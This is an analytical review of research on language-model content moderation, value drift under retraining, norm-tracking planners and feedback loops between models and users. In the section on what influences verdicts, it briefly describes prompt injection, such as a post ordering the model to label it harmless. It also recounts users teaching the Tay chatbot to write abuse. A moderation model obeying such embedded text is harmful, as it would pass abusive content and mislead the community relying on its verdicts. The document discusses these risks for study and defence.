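None of these systems is accurate enough to remove comments on its own. Moderators normally remove about 5% of Reddit comments. If BERT were wrong equally often about comments that moderators remove and comments they keep, then out of 1,000 typical comments it would catch about 40 of the 50 that moderators would remove, but also flag about 180 that they would keep.

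### Moderators who disagree

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, but their figure is 13.5% of *actions*, and every disputed case involves at least two actions. If the figure counts actions, as its wording suggests, at most 290,000 of the 3.7 million comments were disputed, or about one in thirteen. That is still a lot of comments for which a model had no single moderator's verdict to match.

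Many disputes began with a crude keyword filter. In one example, a filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the letters "tren" appeared in the word "entrenched". These disputes support Willner's case, since a model that can follow a written rule should avoid such mistakes. It isn't clear how common such disputes are, because two of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The paper states that automated moderators took part in 46% of disputes, but also that 87% began with an automated action and ended with a human one.

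The researchers then gave six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules. They treated the moderators' last action as the correct answer.

| Type of case | Macro-F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only human moderators | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with an automated moderator | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, only human moderators | 0.39–0.52 |
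| Undisputed, with an automated moderator | 0.38–0.51 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the models did only a little better than chance on the easiest cases and no better than chance when human moderators disagreed.

Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the undisputed cases in the last row were just as hard. Automated moderators sometimes remove comments because an account is new or unpopular, but the models had no information about the account or the thread. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had acted on a whole discussion, and the researchers don't mention leaving these out of the test. A more capable model might not do much better with so little information.

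Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed cases are inherently harder, so better models may not be enough. Their evidence is a score for how much the text x of a comment helps a classifier to predict the final verdict y:

score = log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y)

If seeing the text raises the probability of the correct verdict from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.68. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, the score is −1. Disputes between human moderators scored lower than undisputed human cases across almost the whole range. But the classifier was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, and it too received only the comment, so a stronger model that can see the thread might find these cases easier.

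As with reclaimed slurs, two moderators can understand a comment perfectly and still want different verdicts, and a model that reads comments better cannot satisfy both. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending such cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. An operator using policy-as-prompt could add a third verdict, "ask the moderators", but would then need to check that the model uses it for the right comments.

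### What else influences the verdict

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that the operator's rule is only one of several instructions a model may receive. The company that built the model can add instructions that take priority, and the operator may be unable to see them. A post can also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate the model, such as an order to label the post harmless.

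Neumann and colleagues report no experiment, but other studies support the general point. Alipour and colleagues tried 11 wordings of the same task on four of their models. The standard deviation of macro-F1 scores across wordings was about 0.07 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.03 for the larger one. Rewording the request could therefore change the smaller model's score by more than the difference between the best and worst models on cases that humans did not dispute. Adding an explicit exception for reclaimed slurs had only a limited effect on ShieldGemma's scores.

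Hidden instructions are mainly a concern with models that a company hosts, because an operator who runs CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard on their own computer controls the whole prompt. Habits from training can still affect the model's judgements, and a hostile post can still contain text written to manipulate it. Larger models also seem less sensitive to wording, so that problem may shrink.

Neumann and colleagues also worry about the effects on the forum. Moderators may reword rules so that a machine can follow them, and members then have to follow the reworded rules too. Some moderators might keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder. Moderators who stop judging ordinary comments also lose some of the experience that helps them notice when members' views have changed.

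Chakrabarti and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, that small forums could enforce their own rules instead of accepting a large platform's defaults, without needing engineers to train a classifier. Both outcomes seem possible, and much would depend on whether members can read the prompt, propose changes to it and appeal decisions to a person. None of these studies followed a forum that had adopted such a system.

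### One system for many forums

A new forum has no past decisions for a classifier to learn from. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, try to solve this by using decisions from other forums. They fine-tuned seven small language models, each on 8,000 comments from a different subreddit. Given a comment from an unfamiliar forum, the system estimates which of the seven subreddits the comment most resembles and combines the verdicts of the corresponding models. A second version uses five models that each specialise in one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam.

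On 30 subreddits not used in training, the best combination of subreddit models reached an F1 score of 0.72, and the best combination of violation models reached 0.67. A single model trained on all seven training subreddits scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.52, so combining specialised models helped. But the test left out which subreddit each comment came from, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done with that subreddit's rules.

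The averages again don't show how much results differed between communities. Across two ways of matching comments to models, the subreddit models' scores ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on the gaming forum r/Overwatch. The violation models' scores varied less, from 0.58 to 0.69. This makes sense if forums largely agree about broad offences such as abuse and differ more in their local customs.

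The approach gives a new forum a blend of other forums' standards. That may be a reasonable starting point, but editing the new forum's own rule wouldn't change the verdicts, because the system never receives that rule. The past decisions also date from 2016 and 2017. When the specialist models disagree, Goyal and colleagues' system can recommend review by a moderator, a feature that a policy-as-prompt system could copy.

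### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to moderate Facebook and Instagram. It was also cutting the number of human reviewers. In November, employees told the Guardian that the result was a mess, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rule. They added that it is now harder for users to get these mistakes corrected.

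Meta disputes this. In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, the company says the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average in its latest tests and found 10% more violations. It also says users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, and four fifths of the decisions are about English posts. If the new system makes 7.5 mistakes per 100 decisions in English and 13.5 in every other language, its average is 8.7, which is 13% lower than the human figure. It would still make 35% more mistakes than human reviewers in every language except English. These numbers are invented, and Meta's statement includes no figures by language and no definition of a mistake.

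The evidence on the other side is also limited. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous rate, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But more people may have reported takedowns to the group, and a takedown isn't necessarily a mistake. Meta says most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

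Even confirmed mistakes would be weak evidence about policy-as-prompt. Arab48 reports that Meta combines large language models with older algorithms, and that employees often can't tell why the system made a decision. None of these three news reports states what share of reviews language models have taken over, or whether the models receive the written rule with each post. The staff cuts may also have caused some of the problems, since fewer people remain to correct errors.

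All three reports rely on the Guardian's interviews, so they don't corroborate each other. None mentions an independent check of Meta's figures or its employees' accounts. Outside reviewers could do a useful check by labeling a random sample of posts in each language, then comparing the old and new systems' wrong removals and missed violations on those posts.

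## Retraining, and the effect of models on the standards they learn

A model that learned to treat "gammon" as harmless teasing may be too lenient with borderline comments even with a new rule in its prompt. Changing the model's own standard requires changing its weights, or supplying evidence or explicit norms that override what it learned.

### Five ways to update a system

| Method | What it updates | Main cost | How it fails |
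|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Vocabulary, general knowledge and verdicts | Huge amounts of computing, which usually only the developer can afford | Lag, because most text predates a recent change |
| Continued training on recent judgements | Verdicts and related attitudes | Fresh labels and a shorter training run | Forgetting, and side effects on other judgements |
| Retrieval of recent text | Only what the model reads for the current case | A search for each post | Capture by the loudest posters |
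| Norm records that people can revise | Stated permissions and prohibitions | Somebody has to state each norm in a usable form | No record of unspoken norms |
| Revision of the developer's written principles | The feedback that guides the next round of training | Little to write, but a new training run to apply | One standard for every community, with effects that are hard to predict |

Full retraining changes the most, but it adds newer text to the older text without replacing it. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) built 10,360 pairs of survey questions from 72 countries. Each pair repeats a question about the same country for an older and a newer year, and a model has to estimate how people answered each time. Where opinion had shifted, both estimates were closer to the same year's survey results in 80–87% of pairs, and each was closer to its own year's results in only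 9–15%. The six models included GPT-5.4, so recent training doesn't seem to give a model a clear sense of when attitudes changed.

Feedback from people may reduce the lag. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that the people who rate a model's answers reward present-day attitudes because they live in the present. This is only a possible explanation, and it depends on whom the developer hires as raters.

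Retrieval avoids the wait for training, but frequent posters can dominate the results. Suppose 5% of a forum's members write 60% of the posts about a disputed word. If a search returns 20 typical posts, about 12 will come from this group, and the model may treat their view as the forum's. Taking at most one post per member would help, although members who never post would still have no influence.

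A developer can revise its written principles in an afternoon, but a model trained on the old version keeps the old standard until it is retrained. The effect of retraining depends heavily on the training method.

### What continued training changes

After a model's initial training on text, developers usually adjust it in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through these stages. They tested the models repeatedly with 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

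Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. This probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed its neutrality but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

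Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference optimisation changes these stances very little. The better and worse answers in common datasets often express similar values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values. But some of the changes they measured are fairly large; on climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than Alpaca had on immigration. Preference optimisation could also reshape the model's stances when the researchers built comparisons with a clearer difference in values. A forum that wants to teach a new rule on "gammon" therefore needs pairs of comments that differ on the point the rule addresses, such as an insult and a complaint about the insult.

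In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions more precisely. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats and Republicans. They trained three models on mixes from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, in steps of ten percentage points.

On questions the training had covered, the models generally exaggerated the majority's share of the training answers. If 70% of those answers were Democratic, a model would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions. Some exaggeration is natural when a model gives only its most likely answer, but it also appeared when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to all the possible answers. Letting the models reason before answering reduced it. Whether the exaggeration is a fault depends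 on the task. A forum that decides by majority vote may want the majority's verdict every time, but a chatbot that describes public opinion should not leave out minority views.

The training also shifted answers to questions it had not covered, though by less. A forum that trains a model to remove "gammon" may therefore change the model's verdicts on other insults. This could be useful if members have become stricter about insults in general, but harmful if they object only to that word.

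Liu and colleagues then tried to restore balance in Llama models that already leaned towards one party. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly half-and-half mix was enough, however strongly the model leaned at the start. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns directly from the comparisons, a balanced mix left the model close to its earlier position, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some reinforcement learning methods couldn't restore balance with any mix. An operator who uses DPO to add a few recent judgements may therefore find that the model keeps the old standard.

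A changed preference can also be easier to reverse than an original one. Among models that favoured Democrats after three stages of training, further training on Republican answers flipped 83% of the relevant answers in those that had originally favoured Republicans, but only 28% in those that had favoured Democrats all along. These models are small and the answers are multiple-choice, so the percentages may not carry over to moderation. But the result is a reason to check that a model still follows a new standard after every later update, including updates made for other purposes.

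### Forgetting and the cost of labels

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on general tests:

forgetting = average score before training − average score after training

An average change in test scores can hide an important loss on one test. If nine scores rise by one point and the tenth falls by nine, the average change is zero, even if the tenth test covers violent threats. Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found a systematic loss of general ability linked to the values they trained, but moderation also depends on narrower skills. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), later training can weaken a model's safe behaviour even when the new data are harmless. A forum should therefore keep separate test sets for categories such as threats, harassment and spam,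 and compare each score before and after an update.

Some lost abilities may be recoverable. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) discusses "spurious forgetting", in which the model still holds the knowledge but no longer uses it properly in its answers. If that is the cause, a little retraining on old examples might restore the ability with less effort than teaching it again.

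Collecting fresh labels is also expensive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested a method that needs none. It searches for the set of labels that best predict one another according to the model, and penalises contradictions. These labels matched people's judgements on at least 81% of a sample of everyday moral questions, but the models may have already seen the questions, which come from public datasets.

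The method looks for a standard the model already has, so if members have recently changed their standard, the labels will probably reflect the earlier one. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test judgements over time, and it is hard to see how a model could learn that members have changed their minds without some evidence from them.

### When people's preferences change

Ordinary preference optimisation treats a judgement from two years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO that gives older judgements less weight. A judgement made at time t has the weight

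γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If one step is a week and γ is 0.95, a judgement loses half its weight in about 14 weeks and 93% in a year.

This creates the same trade-off as choosing how many recent examples to use. If members turn against a joke overnight and judgements arrive at a steady rate, the new verdicts will outweigh the old after about 14 weeks with γ at 0.95. Lowering γ to 0.89 cuts this to six weeks, but all past judgements together then carry only as much weight as nine weeks of fresh ones, instead of 20. Discounting also reduces the weight of judgements that are still correct. A forum may see a certain kind of threat only once every two years, and by then, with γ at 0.95, the last example would have less than 1% of its original weight. Using a separate γ for each subject would be safer.

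In the experiments, the method did better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and about as well when they didn't. But Son and colleagues simulated the changes by switching between the opinions of different groups, or between two models that rate answers differently. Real changes might affect only a few subjects, or go back and forth.

People also answer inconsistently without having changed their standard. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, and on average people gave different answers to the same choice 6–20% of the time. They changed their answers more often when a choice had more considerations on both sides.

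Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Simpler reasoning could mean that a participant had worked out what matters or was tired of the survey. A model that followed every change would learn from fatigue as well as reflection, but it would never update if it ignored all change.

A forum can partly separate real changes in members' judgements from random inconsistency by looking at the direction of the changes. Suppose members judge the same 200 posts in two surveys and the majority verdict changes on 20. Random inconsistency should produce about as many changes towards removal as towards keeping. If 18 of the 20 are in the same direction, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand surveys. The forum still wouldn't know why members changed their verdicts, and a heated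 argument the day before could have influenced them all.

### A planner that keeps a record of norms

Explicit records of norms avoid some problems of training because the system can add a norm without changing any weights. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a planner that checks such a record before it acts. The test program, SocialBot, learns what people like and whom it may tell. It stores each statement with the time, the behaviour it covers, the context and whether that behaviour is allowed. By default, it keeps everything private.

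In one test case, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He then says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," followed by "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes. SocialBot works out the answer as follows:

1. It finds that Plato likes juice and soda.
2. For soda, it finds no permission, so it keeps that private.
3. For juice, it finds a permission that covers telling anyone, and a prohibition that covers telling Socrates about any drink.
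4. Neither norm falls wholly within the other, but both apply to telling Socrates about juice. In such an overlap the prohibition wins, whichever came first.
5. It replies that it can't say.

If Plato later adds, "You may tell Socrates that I like juice," the answer changes. The planner treats this permission as an exception because it is narrower than the earlier prohibition. A later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. If Karli asks the system to share her health conditions with her children and later says, "Do not share my medical records," the planner stops telling the children as well. Karli may have meant that, but she may also have assumed that her earlier instruction still stood.

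The planner extends the rules for conflicting norms in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024). SocialBot answered all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues correctly. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result doesn't show that people would want those answers. The dialogues also used simple sentences and a single kind of action.

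By default, the planner would remove every comment that nobody had expressly allowed, so a forum would need to change that setting. Olson and colleagues describe a version that permits whatever nobody has forbidden. A harder problem is that the planner follows one person's norms at a time and can't weigh several people's views. It also depends on people stating their norms. It would therefore suit a member who says "don't call me a gammon" much better than a forum whose members disagree about the word.

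### ProgressGym: values over nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test ways to update a model over a much longer period. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a smaller and a larger Llama 3 model further on text from that century, to stand in for the people of the time. They used a questionnaire to summarise each model's values in 19 numbers, such as how likely it is to favour one moral rule over another in a dilemma.

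The framework sets three tasks for an AI model that receives preferences from each century in turn:

- *Following* means matching the values of the current century.
- *Predicting* means also getting close to the values of later centuries.
- *Co-evolving* adds influence in both directions. The stand-in for people also trains on the AI model's answers, and the score measures how close that stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

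The researchers compared two kinds of algorithm. "Lifelong" algorithms train on the newest preferences, starting either from the latest version of the model (iterative) or from the original (independent). "Extrapolative" algorithms estimate future preferences and train on those estimates. Each worked with either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a separate model to predict people's ratings. The table gives the best result for each combination.

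| Task | Best with RLHF | Best with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Second-order extrapolation, independent (6.75) | Lifelong, iterative (7.03) |
| Predicting | Second-order extrapolation, independent (29.5) | Lifelong, iterative (31.7) |
| Co-evolving | Lifelong (38.6) | Second-order extrapolation (39.0) |

Training on the latest preferences with DPO was best at following and, surprisingly, at predicting, while extrapolation was slightly better at co-evolving. With DPO, all six algorithms scored between 6.6 and 7.0 on following, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. With RLHF, scores ranged from 0.6 to 6.8, and the two extrapolative methods failed to complete the co-evolving task because training broke the model's ability to follow instructions.

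These rankings are fragile. The results table includes no model that was never updated, so it can't show how much any algorithm helped. The paper's formula for first-order extrapolation makes it repeat the latest preferences, which is what a lifelong algorithm does. Yet with RLHF and iterative training, the two scored 0.6 and 3.6 on following. Either the formula contains a mistake, or runs that should be the same can differ widely. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

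The historical models are another weakness. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on medieval text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the century models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the documents are in English. A later project, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), uses a model trained only on historical text. Its answers leaned the same way as the oldest available surveys on five of eight moral questions, while guessing would match about four. Each step in ProgressGym is also a century long, so success there would be little evidence that a model could keep up with an insult that spreads in a month.

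### When models learn from people who learned from models

The co-evolving task represents a loop that may already exist. People consult a model, the model influences what they think, and developers train the next model on what people write and prefer. Social norms could be especially vulnerable to this loop, because they depend on what people expect of each other. If a chatbot had learned from the landlords' public behaviour, it would have confirmed their mistaken belief that others would reject unmarried couples.

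*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead researcher as *ProgressGym*, models this loop mathematically. Each person in a group tries to estimate an unknown number. Each regularly gets a new measurement with some random error, and combines their own evidence with the estimate of a shared AI model, which is itself based on the group's estimates. Everyone also reports their confidence, and more confident estimates count for more.

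The problem is double counting. Each person treats the AI model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion. The AI model then learns her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Let N be the number of participants, including the one AI model. Let λ₁ be the share of a person's stated confidence that the AI model accepts, and λ₂ the share of the AI model's confidence that each person accepts. Lock-in occurs if

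(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI model, the threshold is crossed if both shares exceed 0.1. Each round trip from people to the AI model and back multiplies the recycled confidence by the left-hand side. At 1.1, confidence from an early opinion grows about 117-fold in 50 round trips, while at 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size. Above the threshold, recycled confidence soon far outweighs the new measurements, so later evidence hardly changes anyone's mind.

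The theorem shows that the group will almost certainly not settle on *exactly* the right number, but it doesn't show how far off the group will be. If 100 people begin with independent errors, their average may already be close to the truth, so a "false belief" can be only slightly wrong. The greater danger is that they all share an error, or that the standard changes after the group has become too confident to notice.

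The condition also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. A system with a million users would pass the threshold easily if λ₁ and λ₂ stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Trust can also fall once people learn that the AI model is repeating their own views. People also talk to each other, check facts and notice when a forecast fails.

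### Simulated people

To simulate the loop in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues created 100 agents with GPT-4.1-Nano and gave them opinions on one of four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debate. Another copy of the model acted as an authority. It summarised all the opinions and sent the summary back to the agents, who updated their views. The agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority, which they believed to be an expert.

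On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion of the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Eight runs of the simulation gave similar results.

Double counting alone should make the group more confident in something near its average opinion, so it doesn't explain the move from the middle to an extreme. GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings, or the way it summarises arguments, may have caused that. Running the simulation with an authority that never sees the agents' opinions would help separate these causes from the effect of the loop.

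Simulated people may also conform more than real ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants revised each other's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and agents kept a better balance. The review also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks became less polarised, and a study in which interaction with AI amplified small human biases. The evidence on mixed groups is therefore less one-sided than the simulation's results.

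### What the WildChat data support

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over roughly a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is higher when randomly chosen pairs of concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

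They tested two predictions. The first was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

The second was that the trend would turn downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. This happened on the main measure at all three replacements they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. The researchers then examined the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and date. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

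The paper's abstract reports "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but the main test is for a change in the *slope* of the trend. Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that beliefs had converged. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides raise the same concept, so measured diversity could fall while they disagree as much as before.

Timing also casts doubt on the loop, which requires the new version to have learned from people whom an earlier version had influenced. The training cutoff given earlier for GPT-3.5-turbo is September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. If that cutoff applies to the versions in WildChat, their initial training contained no text by ChatGPT users, so any influence must have come through later feedback. The study has no record of what feedback OpenAI used.

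Several other explanations predict lower diversity without a loop:

| Explanation | How it could lower diversity | How to tell it apart from a loop |
|---|---|---|
| The new version behaves differently | It refuses some topics or is better at certain tasks, so people ask different things | The fall also occurs if the new version learned nothing from recent users |
| Different people or tasks | Users with varied interests leave, or take some tasks to another model | The fall disappears when researchers assign similar users to each version at random |
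| Many people use the same model | It gives them all similar ideas | Diversity is lower than among non-users, but doesn't keep falling as models learn from them |

Other research supports the last explanation. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews a study in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Other studies it covers found similar losses of variety in shared writing and brainstorming. None of these effects requires the model to learn from its users. People's goals may matter too. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment comparing writers rewarded for originality with writers under another incentive, both with and without AI.

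WildChat therefore gives some evidence that new versions affect what users write about, but only weak evidence that a feedback loop is the cause. A developer could test this by training two versions that differ only in whether they learn from recent users, then randomly assigning people to one or the other. If the loop matters, diversity should fall further among people using the version that learns from users, and the difference should grow over several rounds of training. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials and note that AI companies are in the best position to run them.

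### Loops that bypass people's opinions

Models can also pass values directly to other models. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions diverged in the same direction as their teachers', although the training included no opinion questions. This happened with every subject and student model they tested, and with every method they used to train the teachers. Developers often use one model to label data for another, as CoPE's developers did with a tool that runs on GPT-4, so a standard could survive in new systems after people have abandoned it.

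A moderation system can create a smaller loop by controlling which evidence it later learns from. If it removes every comment containing "gammon", members can never ignore the word or laugh at it. In later training data, the forum's remaining posts would suggest that members don't use the word, and the past removals would suggest that they don't want it, but the system's own decisions would have produced both patterns.

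The forum could break this loop by asking members to judge a random sample of comments before the system's verdict takes effect. If the system decides to remove 100 comments a day, sending 2% of them to members would produce about 60 judgements a month. That is enough to estimate, to within about 13 percentage points, the share of those comments that members would keep. A month of judgements would reveal a large change in members' views, but a small change would take longer to detect. Members would have to judge without seeing the system's verdict, because it could influence their answers.

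## Whether a system should follow current standards

Suppose the members' monthly judgements show that they now want to keep most of the "gammon" jokes the system removes. The operator can edit the rule or retrain the classifier until the system's verdicts match the members' again. Whether she should do so depends on why the members' verdicts should govern the system.

### The argument for keeping up

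Leibo and colleagues write that AI systems will need to follow norms because norms change, sometimes rapidly. An argument from fairness supports them:

1. It is unfair to penalise people under a standard they had no reason to expect.
2. What people have reason to expect depends on the standards of their community.
3. Those standards change.
4. A system with a fixed standard will therefore sooner or later penalise people unfairly.
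5. So a system that judges people must keep up with their standards.

Each step is plausible, but "keep up" can mean either knowing members' standards or adopting them. To avoid taking members by surprise, a system only has to know what they expect. For example, a forum can remove jokes that most members enjoy, provided it has warned them, because a posted rule gives fair notice even to people who dislike it.

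Always applying the newest standard can also deny people fair notice. A member who posted a joke in 2019, when nearly everyone accepted such jokes, can reasonably complain if a moderator bans her for it in 2021. A system that stores only the latest standard can't judge her by the one that prevailed when she posted.

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) separates the question of what a population thinks people should do from that of what the system itself should think. An antisemitic post is evidence only about the first question. Knowing the community's current standard justifies adopting it only if that standard is the right one for the system to act on.

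This premise is nearly always true for conventions, but it can be false for moral principles. For example, a forum's members may enjoy mocking a man's skin condition even though it is wrong to do so. Defenders of following current standards can answer that members have a better claim to set their forum's rules than the company that supplies the classifier. This is a good argument for giving members authority over the rules, but such authority usually has limits.

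### A perfect follower in the past

Leibo and colleagues themselves point out that people once considered it appropriate to behave as slavery required. A system that perfectly followed the standards of such a society would have endorsed slavery. As a moderator, it would also have removed abolitionist posts that the community found offensive. Present standards presumably contain serious mistakes too, so a system that followed them perfectly would endorse some of those mistakes.

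A system that never updated could be even worse, because one built in the same society would have gone on endorsing slavery after abolition. The example therefore favours a fixed standard only if somebody has a better standard than that society's.

The point about abolitionist posts is harder to answer, because standards change partly through public challenges. A system that follows current standards and penalises every challenge to them keeps dissenters from finding each other, and may then treat their silence as agreement. So even an operator who wants to follow her members' standard has a reason to protect posts that argue against it.

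### Fitting the standard to the context

Leibo and colleagues argue that a system should follow the standard that fits the context. In their theory of appropriateness, a behaviour is normative if a community has an established pattern of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. They call signals of approval and disapproval *sanctions*, which can range from a mild remark to a ban. They doubt that humanity has deep shared values for an AI system to discover and serve. In their view, people disagree about fundamental matters and live together because norms, courts and legislatures contain their conflicts.

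A single standard would not suit every AI system, since a comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten assistant should not talk the same way. Leibo and colleagues want the provider of a general model to supply basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities to adapt their own copies. Each copy would keep learning from members' ordinary expressions of approval and disapproval, and from records of past bans.

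They add two precautions because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught Tay to write abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. A system should check whether the people teaching it a norm are trustworthy, and wait to act on a new norm until the norm has passed safety tests.

Following a community's current standards suits everyday moderation well, but it helps little when the community's norm is itself the problem. Leibo and colleagues describe an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They think there is no single answer to whether the provider should prevent such uses, and suggest that public participation might produce an acceptable policy. The provider's safeguards would have to stop the chatbot from following the instruction, and somebody must choose those safeguards on grounds other than what the network finds appropriate.

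Leibo and colleagues also hope that people will leave communities whose standards they dislike, though they recognise that leaving can require sacrifices. Outsiders whom a community attacks cannot protect themselves this way, because they are not members.

### Fixing the morals and learning the conventions

Olson would give the system a few moral axioms, such as a prohibition on harming others, that no later data can override. A system that takes all its standards from data can be right only by luck, because it could have learned the opposite from different data. The system would learn everything else, but it would accept a moral norm only if it could trace the norm back to an axiom. It would learn conventions from people, since a convention has no deeper justification to find.

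The proposed test adapts questions psychologists have asked children. Researchers train the system on ordinary examples, then on examples with the verdicts reversed. The system should change its judgements about what to wear to a meeting but not about killing. Olson and Forbus (2023) report in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* that a norm learner with built-in prohibitions could still judge moral situations correctly, and learn conventions, under hostile training. This is evidence that such prohibitions protect against manipulation, but it can't show that they are right.

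Olson raises the main objection to fixed axioms, which is that they may give the people who write them a higher status than the people who supply the data. Olson replies that the axioms should be so abstract that they depend little on any one society's outlook. But an abstract axiom settles few cases. "Do not harm others" doesn't determine whether "gammon" harms anyone, and Olson accepts that a system needs a lot of experience to work out what counts as harm. If it gets that experience from the forum, members can persuade it that the targets don't mind, and so change its verdicts without changing the axiom. More specific axioms would prevent this, but they would also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them.

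Olson and colleagues' later planner shows that much work remains. It handles only one person's norms at a time and can use them only to block actions, so it treats "you must share my records with my children" as permission to share the records, not a requirement.

### Anticipating moral progress

ProgressGym aims to get AI systems ahead of current standards. Qiu and colleagues argue that merely following current values reinforces the status quo, and that a system trained on today's judgements will inherit today's moral blind spots. They want AI systems to learn how moral views have improved, as with the abolition of slavery, and to help that process continue. When slavery was still widely accepted, such a system might have supported abolition early.

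To improve on current standards, a system would have to distinguish improvements from other changes. Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, which they present as a safeguard against misuse. Yet two of their three tests reward closeness to the values of later centuries, whatever those values are. If a society became crueller, the system that adopted its crueller values earliest would score best. Preventing this requires judging which changes were improvements, which is the kind of assumption they wanted to avoid. They also mention using AI to assist moral philosophy, which might supply reasons for changing a standard rather than just evidence of a trend.

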